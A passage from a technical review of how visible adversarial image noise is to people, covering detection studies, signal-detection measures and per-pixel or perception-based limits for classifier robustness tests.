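4. Show the noise at several strengths, from too faint to see to obvious.
5. Fit a curve to the answers and read the threshold from it.
6. Measure flat and textured regions separately.

None of the experiments on adversarial noise described below includes all six.

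### Showing the original

The observers' task has to match the claim being tested. To show that nobody can tell an altered image from its original, observers need to see both. Switching between the two in the same place is the hardest test for the attacker, because every changed pixel flickers. When the images are side by side, observers have to remember one while they look at the other. A test without the original supports only the weaker claim that someone who comes across the altered image won't suspect it, because noise can pass for film grain or poor compression.

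The answer options also affect the result. To test the patch attack in *IAP*, 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed 20 pairs of images, each with one clean and one altered image. They could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right one was, both looked clean or both looked adversarial. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the *IAP* pairs and in 94.5% of the pairs from another patch attack. This gap leaves little doubt that the *IAP* patch is harder to see. The 4.2% is harder to interpret, because every pair contained an altered image and anyone who was unsure could answer "both look clean". If participants had been forced to choose one image, those with only a faint impression of the patch would have been right more than half the time.

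Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested whether people could see perturbations computed to change the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. On each trial, an online participant saw two images for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey, and reported whether they were completely identical. Each perturbed image and its clean version were shown in four kinds of trial: clean then perturbed, perturbed then clean, perturbed twice, and clean twice. Anyone who guessed, or who always gave the same answer, would therefore be right half the time. Every tenth trial showed two different photographs to check attention, and participants got 97.4% of these right.

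The 50 participants completed about 138,000 trials. At the smallest budget, their accuracy was 51%, and they answered "different" only 2 percentage points more often when the images differed than when they were the same.

That budget is an L2 norm of 1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which for a colour image 224 pixels wide is a root-mean-square change of about 0.66 steps. By comparison, a change of 8/255 at every value has an L2 norm of about 12. The images were about 8 degrees wide, and at that size the earlier calculation for random colour noise on a large light sky gives a threshold of about 1 step. Noise this weak could therefore go unseen even without texture to hide it, so the result provides no evidence about masking. The short exposures and the grey gap also made the task harder than it would be if observers could switch freely between the two images.

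### A known screen and distance

Participants in online studies use their own screens, so Guo and colleagues could only estimate the size of their images from typical monitors and viewing distances. The uncertainty is largest for fine noise, which is much easier to see from close up. An online experiment can reduce this uncertainty by telling participants how far away to sit and asking them to resize a rectangle on the screen until it matches a bank card, which gives the size of a pixel.

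In a laboratory, researchers can control the screen directly. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tested all participants in one room on the same 27-inch monitor, using software written for vision experiments, and showed each image for 2 seconds. Participants then rated how they felt about the artifacts on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings can rank attacks by how much they spoil a picture, but they don't provide a detection threshold.

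### Counting false alarms

An observer who calls every image altered will catch every altered image. The share of altered images that observers catch, the hit rate $H$, therefore means little without the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of clean images that they call altered. The measure $d'$ combines the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This is the same $d'$ as in the forced-choice formula, and 1 is again a common choice of threshold. The need for it isn't peculiar to people. *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats* uses $d'$ because animals sometimes respond when there is no stimulus.

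A user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows how much the correction matters. The researchers developed M-Attack-V2, an attack that makes models describe a picture as if it showed something else. They showed people 50 images, 25 of them altered, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". With a pixel limit of 16, participants caught 42% of the altered images, and the researchers concluded that the other 58% pass a human check. But participants also labelled 98% of the clean images correctly, a false-alarm rate of only 2%:

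$$d' = z(0.42) - z(0.02) = -0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85.$$

If the observers had also called 42% of the clean images perturbed, $d'$ would be zero, and the same hit rate would be no evidence that they could see the noise.

A $d'$ of 1.85 is well above threshold. In a forced choice between the clean and the altered image, the same people should be right about 90% of the time. They missed more than half of the altered images because they said "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure. With a neutral cut-off, they would have caught about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones.

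With a limit of 8, observers caught 27.4% of the altered images and labelled 93.1% of the clean ones correctly, which gives a $d'$ of 0.88. That is just below threshold and corresponds to 73% correct in a forced choice.

These values are approximate. At a limit of 16, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a $d'$ of 2.1, and 4% would give 1.6. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally visible in every image. If it was instead obvious in some images and invisible in the rest, the results would fit noise that was obvious in about 41% of images at a limit of 16 and 22% at a limit of 8. Masking makes this plausible, because the noise would become visible first in images with a lot of sky. Separate results for each image could distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers report only averages.

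In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks that have no pixel limit, each participant rated 106 images, real and altered, on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). The researchers argue that a rating scale provides more insight than a forced yes or no. It also lets an analyst compute hits and false alarms at several cut-offs, first counting only the most confident "modified" ratings and then including less confident ones. If $d'$ stays about the same at every cut-off, the observers' caution isn't distorting it.

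### Why two studies disagree about 8/255

The 27.4% in the M-Attack-V2 study conflicts with the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. For that paper, Timothy Redgrave and Adam Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images of birds, 224 pixels wide. The images came from ten photographs, each in a clean version and four versions perturbed with limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants had to decide whether each image was perturbed. They did poorly on the weakest noise but caught a majority of the images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

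Part of the gap could come from differences in how readily participants called an image perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate, but they discuss only the hit rates and don't compute $d'$. Their $d'$ at 8/255 would match the 0.88 of the M-Attack-V2 study only if participants called about 48% of the clean birds perturbed. If the false-alarm rate was 10%, $d'$ would be about 2.1, and the noise really was much easier to see in their study.

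Several features of the survey made "perturbed" a more likely answer. Four out of five images contained noise, compared with half in the M-Attack-V2 study. Before starting, participants also saw two example pairs, each with a clean image and an altered one, at 8/255 in one pair and 1/255 in the other, so they knew what the noise looked like. The M-Attack-V2 paper mentions no such examples. Each bird also appeared in all five versions, so participants could compare an image with other versions they remembered.

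The noise differed too. At a limit of 8, the M-Attack-V2 noise had a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 steps, so it didn't reach the limit everywhere. Redgrave and Czajka attacked two ordinary classifiers, and noise that fools a classifier may not have the same pattern as noise that misleads a vision-language model.

The choice of images may matter most for masking. Bird photographs often have plain sky, water or out-of-focus leaves behind the bird, and these backgrounds hide little noise. The M-Attack-V2 study used images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Neither study reports results by background, so this explanation is untested.

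A third study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), describes a way of altering photographs of faces to prevent image generators from learning a person's likeness. The researchers made 30 pairs of original and altered photographs for each limit and asked volunteers to identify the altered ones. The volunteers were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 but did no better than chance at 4/255, the limit at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most of the altered bird images.

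| Study | Was the original available? | Altered images caught at 8/255 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka, birds | Elsewhere in the set | Over 80% | At least 0.8 with 50% false alarms, 2.5 with 5% |
| M-Attack-V2 study, mixed photographs | No | 27.4% | 0.88 |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, faces | Yes, in pairs | 60.8% | About 0.4 |

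The last value assumes that volunteers had to choose one image from each pair. Seeing the images in pairs should have made the noise easier to find, yet this $d'$ is the lowest in the table. This may be because the face photographs had a high resolution, and a screen that shrank them to fit would have averaged away some of the finest noise.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that untrained operators could usually identify noise at 8/255 as the cause of a model's mistake. The survey supports this for people who are looking for noise and have just seen an example. An operator who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less.

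### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Sen and colleagues let participants strengthen the noise until they could just notice it, instead of using fixed budgets. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels wide, and applied ten patterns of change to each. Eight patterns were blocks, scattered dots, single pixels or changes around the animal's eyes, and two came from attacks on a classifier. Participants controlled the strength with the arrow keys and could return to the original at any time.

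Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture stayed clean for 19 presses and became very noisy at the 20th. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who missed that point by more than two presses in any of the four trials, which left 42 people.

Two patterns added to the panda image show that pixel norms can fail to predict visibility. Each pattern changed every value by the same amount, up or down, so every pixel norm assigns the two the same size when that amount is equal. The median participant noticed the first, noise from the fast gradient sign method, at about 4 steps. The second raised all the dark values and lowered all the light ones, which slightly reduced the picture's contrast, and the median participant noticed it at 9.5 steps.

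Visibility also depends on colour. On the panda, 288 scattered red values had to change by 57.5 steps before the median participant noticed. When the 288 values were instead all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, a change of 31 steps was enough.

Sen and colleagues also looked for the norm that came closest to what people saw. A $p$-norm raises the size of each change to the power $p$, adds the results and takes the $p$-th root. With a small $p$, the total depends mostly on how many values change, and as $p$ grows the largest change dominates. For the right norm, every image at the point of just noticeable difference would have the same size. The two blocks on the cat, which people noticed at 35 steps for the small one and 12 for the large one, show how far each norm is from this:

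| Norm | Small block, 288 values | Large block, 30,603 values | Larger value relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| 2-norm | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

The 3-norm varied least over all the patterns, and it also varied less than SSIM and distances computed inside a trained network. This fits Watson's DCT model, which combines errors with a fourth power. But no value of $p$ can account for the two whole-image patterns on the panda, and Sen and colleagues present the 3-norm only as the best approximation among the measures they tried.

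The experiment gives stronger evidence about pattern and position than about masking, because it used three photographs and never compared the same noise on a flat region and a textured one. On the macaw, noise from the stronger of the two attacks became noticeable at a root-mean-square change of about 2 steps, close to the earlier estimate for random colour noise on a large light sky. This could be because people searched for the smoothest part of the picture, but the experiment didn't record where they looked.

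The ranking experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, in which people picked the 20 most altered images out of 40, also compared patterns under one budget. Converting the norms that the researchers report into steps shows how much of the limit of 16 each attack used:

| Attack | Average change (steps, root mean square) | Share of its images that people picked |
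|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

The shares only rank the attacks. The two attacks with the most noise ranked highest, but AnyAttack stood out far more than SSA-CWA even though its noise was slightly weaker. The patterns must have differed visibly, perhaps in how coarse they were or how much of the noise fell on flat regions.

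### Separate thresholds for sky and gravel

No study seems to have measured thresholds for adversarial noise region by region. Alam and colleagues mapped thresholds across whole photographs, but for faint stripes. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) compared people with neural networks on noise added to the same photographs, but the noise wasn't adversarial. In *GreedyFool*, Liu and colleagues changed the pixel values in a 3-by-3 window by 100, first in a smooth part of a picture and then in a textured part. They report that the change was easy to see in the smooth part and difficult to recognise in the textured one, but they showed this on only one picture at one strength. Göpfert and colleagues ran a user study comparing noise over the whole picture with noise limited to high-entropy regions. Their results also support texture masking, but they didn't measure a threshold.

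A direct experiment could apply existing attacks to photographs that contain both sky and gravel. The experimenter would mark the two regions by hand and make three altered versions of each photograph: one with noise only in the sky, one with noise only in the gravel and one with noise in both. The marked regions should have equal areas, because noise is easier to see in a larger patch. The noise should also fade out at the border, because a sharp edge would be visible. On each trial, the observer would see the clean image and one altered version in random order and pick the altered one.

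To vary the strength, Sen and colleagues scaled a fixed pattern, while Redgrave and Czajka used a separate perturbation for each limit. Scaling a fixed pattern gives a cleaner threshold because only the strength changes, though the weaker versions may no longer fool the model. Using separate perturbations shows how visible working attacks are, but the pattern may change along with the limit. With either method, rounding to whole steps distorts patterns that change pixels by only one or two steps.

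A common curve for forced-choice results is

$$P(s) = \tfrac12 + \left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right)\left(1 - e^{-(s/\alpha)^{\beta}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the noise, $P$ the share of correct answers, $\beta$ the steepness of the curve and $\lambda$ the rate of lapses. The constant $\alpha$ is the threshold, the strength at which observers are right about 82% of the time if they never lapse. Fitting the curve to the sky trials and the gravel trials separately gives two thresholds, and their ratio measures how much the gravel hides this particular noise.

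The models' estimates of the ratio between the gravel and sky thresholds differ so much that even a rough measurement would help. The JND recipe gave thresholds of 9.8 steps for gravel and 4.7 for sky, a ratio of about 2. Chandler and colleagues measured thresholds for compression noise, and the threshold on strong texture was about 15 times that on nearly flat patches. Their strongest textures had more contrast than ordinary gravel, so the true ratio for gravel may lie between 2 and 15.

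The version with noise in both regions tests whether observers detect the noise from the flat sky alone. If its threshold matches the threshold for noise only in the sky, observers are probably relying on the sky, and an attacker would gain nothing by weakening the noise in the gravel.

Showing that noise is invisible takes more trials than showing that it is visible. If observers get 20 out of 40 trials right, their true accuracy could still be as high as 63%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a true accuracy of 55% takes about 270 trials with exactly half correct. The real number is higher because answers from the same person or about the same picture tend to be alike. The result also applies only to the pictures, screens and noise strengths tested.

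## Setting visibility-based limits in robustness tests

A robustness test lets an attacker change each image within a fixed limit and usually reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack in the test. Many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a limit of 8/255.

A robustness test with a limit of 8/255 includes some attacks that anyone would notice and excludes others that people would miss. On a large light sky, random colour noise of ±8 is about four times the detection threshold, but the test still counts it as a successful attack if it fools the classifier. In gravel, a change of 9 steps may be invisible (the JND recipe put the threshold at 9.8), but the limit excludes it.

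A uniform limit can hide a difference between two classifiers. Suppose a photograph is half sky and half gravel. For classifier A, each step of change raises the loss by 1 unit at a sky pixel and 3 at a gravel pixel. For classifier B, the figures are 3 in the sky and 1 in the gravel. By the linear approximation used earlier, a uniform limit of 8 raises the loss by an average of 16 units per pixel for both. With a limit of 2 in the sky and 10 in the gravel, close to the earlier visibility estimates, the rise is still 16 for A but only 8 for B. The two classifiers score the same under the uniform limit, although A is twice as sensitive to noise that people would miss.

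### A separate limit for each pixel

Adversarial training is the most common defence in these tests. At each training step, an attack alters the images within a limit, and the classifier learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Researchers must therefore choose a limit for training as well as for testing.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, write a limit that varies between inputs as

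$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix. If $\Omega$ has entries only on its diagonal and the norm is L-infinity, pixel $i$ may change by up to $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. Setting each $\Omega_{ii}$ to one divided by a visibility map's value turns the map into a limit. If $\Omega$ instead splits the noise into wave patterns and divides each coefficient by its threshold, the formula sets a limit for each frequency.

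Erdemir and colleagues tested the idea on malware, loan applications and spam accounts, not on images. For spam, they chose $\Omega$ so that the changes followed the way features vary together in legitimate accounts. With training changes of the same average size, the non-uniform detector withstood 81% of attacks by the fast gradient sign method, against 40% for the uniform one, and 62% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, against 53%. Neither attack took $\Omega$ into account, so the robustness carried over to uniform attacks. It is uncertain whether this would also happen with photographs, because the features of an account differ in scale and meaning far more than pixels do.

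Croce and Hein did train on images, using the map that limits each pixel by the variation in its row and column. They compared classifiers trained under five regimes on CIFAR-10, with 500 test images for the attacks:

| Limit in training | Accuracy on clean images | Map-limited attack on 100 pixels | Any-colour attack on 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 88.4% | 27.6% | 2.2% |
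| Uniform (L-infinity) | 79.9% | 50.4% | 10.8% |
| L2 norm | 80.4% | 53.2% | 13.8% |
| Few pixels, any colour | 82.3% | 34.6% | 46.0% |
| Few pixels, limited by the map | 76.2% | 62.8% | 5.6% |

Training under the map's limits worked best against attacks that stayed within them, but it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and gave almost no protection when an attacker could set ten pixels to any colour. Uniform training gave about two-thirds of the same gain against the map-limited attack.

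The advantage of map training may also be smaller than the table suggests, because Croce and Hein trained and tested with the same attack method. Under their other map-limited attack, the map-trained classifier scored 67.6% and the L2-trained one 66.0%, a difference of eight images. The comparison doesn't include an attack that can change every pixel by up to 8/255, so it doesn't show how map training affects the standard score.

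### Limits that follow what the classifier uses

Some training methods vary the limit according to which pixels matter to the classifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, use a heat map of the regions that most influence the answer (this is a different group from those behind *AdvJND* and the smooth attack). The training limit is

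$$|\delta_i| \le \begin{cases} 8/255 & \text{in influential regions} \\ 7/255 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

They got the idea from a small experiment. They divided each picture into quarters, allowed changes of up to 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three, and trained one network for each of two layouts. Moving the low-limit quarter from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.8% to 78.0% and robust accuracy from 46.8% to 47.7%. A difference of about one point between two networks could partly be chance, but it suggests that the position of the limits matters even when their total stays the same.

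On CIFAR-10, their full method raised clean accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a uniform limit of 8/255 stayed at about 42%. Clean accuracy rose more on pictures of house numbers, from 91.1% to 93.1%.

The heat map doesn't measure how visible noise is. It lowers the limit in a clear sky behind a horse, as a visibility map would, but it also lowers the limit in the gravel around a smooth white car, where noise is harder to see than on the car.

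Redgrave and Czajka use the opposite rule in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. During training, they allow no change at all to the important pixels and up to 8/255 everywhere else, so that the classifier can learn from fine detail that noise would otherwise destroy. In the test, the attacker may change every pixel. For a large network on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave these accuracies at different uniform limits:

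| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform limit | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule | 78.5% | 73.9% | 68.7% | 57.2% | 33.8% |
| Redgrave and Czajka's rule | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

Redgrave and Czajka's method is ahead at ε = 1/255 but 9 points behind at 8/255, so the choice of ε determines which classifier looks more robust. They argue that robustness at small limits matters more because people in their survey usually spotted the stronger noise. Using a detection experiment to choose one limit for all pixels is the simplest way to bring visibility into a test, but it still allows the same noise on sky as on gravel.

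In the table, Zhang and colleagues' rule did worse than uniform training at every limit, but on a smaller network both rules beat uniform training at every limit. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the network and the training set-up.

### Limits on a learned distance

Another approach replaces the norm with a distance that a neural network computes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, the network-based score mentioned earlier. They scale the network's signals at each position to the same total strength, adjust for the size of each layer, and join them into one long list $\phi(x)$. The limit is

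$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

To check that this distance tracks visibility, they showed people online a clean image and an altered one for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 1,000 answers for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across attacks and strengths, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

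Laidlaw and colleagues also used the answers to set limits for five kinds of attack at roughly equal visibility. Besides the two norms, these were changes to JPEG coefficients, small shifts in the positions of pixels, and shifts in colour. The accuracies below are for photographs from 100 ImageNet classes:

| Attack | Trained with L-infinity | Trained with L2 | Trained with LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
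| None | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG coefficients | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Small shifts | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Colour shifts | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Correct under all five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest LPIPS attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The classifier trained with L-infinity gets more than half the images right under L-infinity attack but only 3.7% under L2 noise that is about as visible. L2 training carries over well, with 46.1% accuracy against L-infinity noise. Training with LPIPS gives the most even results, but it lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and accuracy under the L-infinity attack by 11 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a limit of 8/255 fell further, from 49.0% to 30.2%.

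The LPIPS distance also makes attacks harder to run. With a uniform limit, clipping each pixel brings a perturbation back within bounds. With LPIPS, finding the closest permitted image is a hard problem, which Laidlaw and colleagues solve only approximately. They skip this step in training to save time, so some training images exceed the limit. In the version in the table, the network being trained also computes the distance, so the limit changes as the network learns.

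The correlation of 0.94 comes from averages over many images. It shows that LPIPS can rank types and strengths of attack, but not that it can distinguish visible noise on sky from hidden noise on gravel within one picture. LPIPS also does not account for viewing distance, so it gives the same result for a picture on a phone and on a wall-sized screen.

### Limits from a JND map

A test based on a JND map is easy to specify. The attacker may change each pixel by

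$$|\delta_i| \le \alpha\,T_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the map's threshold, computed from the clean image, and $\alpha$ is one number for the whole test. An existing attack needs only two changes: the size of each step becomes proportional to $T_i$, and the program clips each pixel to its own limit.

The clipping has to happen at every step of the attack. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested a related restriction in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, adding a per-pixel cap to attacks with a fixed total change (an L1 limit). When the attack obeyed the cap throughout, it succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than when they clipped the finished noise. Applying a JND map only to finished noise could therefore make a weak classifier look robust.

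Choosing $\alpha$ is harder, because no single value corrects a map whose limits are too high in one region and too low in another. With Yang's rule and $\alpha = 1$, the light sky gets a limit of 4.7 steps, above the estimates of 1.6 to 3.6 for random noise. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 lowers the sky's limit to about 2.4, but it also lowers the gravel's to 4.9, probably well below what gravel can hide. Even at that setting, a black corner, where thresholds are least predictable, would get a limit of 10 steps.

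Results from different laboratories would also be hard to compare, because the threshold for the same gravel ranged from 6.9 to 19.6 steps depending on the published formula and the constants. A report of "60% accuracy at the JND" would mean little without the exact map, the value of $\alpha$ and the intended screen and viewing distance.

Some papers also use JND for a model's threshold instead of a person's. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Zhao et al., 2021), an attack gradually distorts a picture, and the just noticeably different image is the first one the model mislabels.

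### Why many tests keep one epsilon

A single ε avoids most of these problems. Anyone can compute it from two image files, without a map, a screen or a trained network. A score at 8/255 therefore refers to the same set of changes in every laboratory, and researchers can compare defences published years apart. Shirian and colleagues, who study what norm limits leave out, also credit them with making comparisons reproducible.

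A uniform limit also suits certificates, which are proofs that no change within a limit can alter the classifier's answer. If the received image is within 8 steps of the original, the original is also within 8 steps of the received image. A certificate for the received image therefore covers the original, which the defender never sees. A JND map loses this symmetry because noise adds texture, which raises the thresholds computed from the received image.

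Certificates don't require the limit to be uniform, however. Erdemir and colleagues adapted a method that replaces each non-linear step of the network with linear bounds and then computes the worst case. For separate pixel limits $\varepsilon_i$, the limits enter the final bound through

$$\sum_i |\nu_i|\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\nu_i$ measures how strongly pixel $i$ can move the bound. A uniform limit is the case where every $\varepsilon_i$ is equal. In their spam test, the method certified 35% of accounts under a uniform limit and 80% under a non-uniform one for the same detector. The two figures cover different sets of changes, so the higher one isn't a stronger guarantee. Because $\Omega$ was the same for every account, these certificates also keep the symmetry that a map computed from each image would lose.

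The best argument for a single ε is that robustness tests measure stability, which doesn't depend on whether the noise is hidden. Someone who notices speckle in the sky still sees a truck, so a classifier that answers "horse" has made a mistake that the person would not make. Attackers may not need to hide their noise either, since often nobody looks at the pictures that an automatic filter processes. On this view, excluding visible noise from the test would leave out real failures.

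This argument justifies testing visible noise, but it doesn't justify stopping at 8 steps, because a change of 20 steps in gravel also leaves the truck recognisable. Stability under one norm also doesn't imply stability in general, as the fall from 55.7% to 3.7% in Laidlaw and colleagues' results shows. A uniform limit is a sensible standard for comparing training methods and for proofs, but a claim that a classifier withstands attacks nobody would notice needs a limit based on visibility, with its map and viewing conditions stated.

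Adding a second simple limit partly achieves this. Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks on standard classifiers in 18 combinations of attack, model and image set. In every combination, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each value kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. At the caps they selected, the largest change typically fell by 80%. In one case on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

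Reporting both an L1 limit and a cap on the change to each pixel is almost as easy as reporting one number, and the cap rules out the drastic changes to single pixels that an L1 limit alone permits. However, the best cap varied between attacks and models, and the same cap still applies to smooth sky and textured gravel.

### If the easiest images to fool hide noise worst

Texture may affect the classifier as well as the viewer. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, found that attacks succeed more often on images whose main object is small, weakly textured and low in contrast. Their measure, object texture intensity, adds up the texture on the object and divides by the size of the whole image:

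$$\text{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\|\,\text{object}(x)\odot(f * x)\,\big\|_1.$$

Here $f * x$ is the output of a Sobel filter, $\text{object}(x)$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the number of colour channels, the height and the width. The measure needs no access to the classifier under attack.

Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by this score. They computed noise on one classifier with a uniform limit of 10/255 and used it against eight others. On the lowest-scoring tenth of the images, the average success rate was 13.4% higher than on randomly chosen images. Against adversarially trained classifiers, it was 12.2% higher.

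Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for why some images are easier to attack than others, but their experiments don't separate them. One is that a small or faint object gives the classifier less evidence, so the image starts closer to the point where the label changes. The other is that strong texture on the object may compete with the fine detail in the noise. In their sturgeon photographs, for example, murky underwater pictures were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above water.

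If noise fools a classifier most easily on plain images, the attacker has to hide it where people see it most easily. Suppose a misty picture needs noise of 4/255 to fool the classifier, but people see noise there at 2/255. A gravelly picture needs 8/255, but people don't see noise there until 10/255. A uniform test at 4/255 records a failure only on the misty picture, while a test limited to unseen noise records one only on the gravelly picture.

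Tests with a uniform ε may therefore exaggerate the danger to plain images and understate it for textured ones. Their scores would also depend on the mix of images, since attacks at the same ε would succeed more often on birds against the sky than on street scenes. Reporting robust accuracy separately for plain and textured images would reveal this difference without a new kind of limit.

The finding doesn't establish such a trade-off, though, because Liang and colleagues didn't measure visibility, and their score covers texture only on the object, while much of the noise may lie in the background. The score also depends heavily on object size. An object that fills a tenth of the picture with an average gradient of 60 gets the same score as one that fills six-tenths with a gradient of 10. In their comparison, object size alone generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole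 image did.

A small, smooth bird on gravel could then be the most dangerous case. Its low score predicts that the classifier is easy to fool, and the gravel can hide noise. An attack could use the gravel this way only if the classifier responds to changes in the background. To test this, an experiment could place the same object on plain and textured backgrounds, limit the noise to the background, and measure how often the attack succeeds and how often people see the noise.
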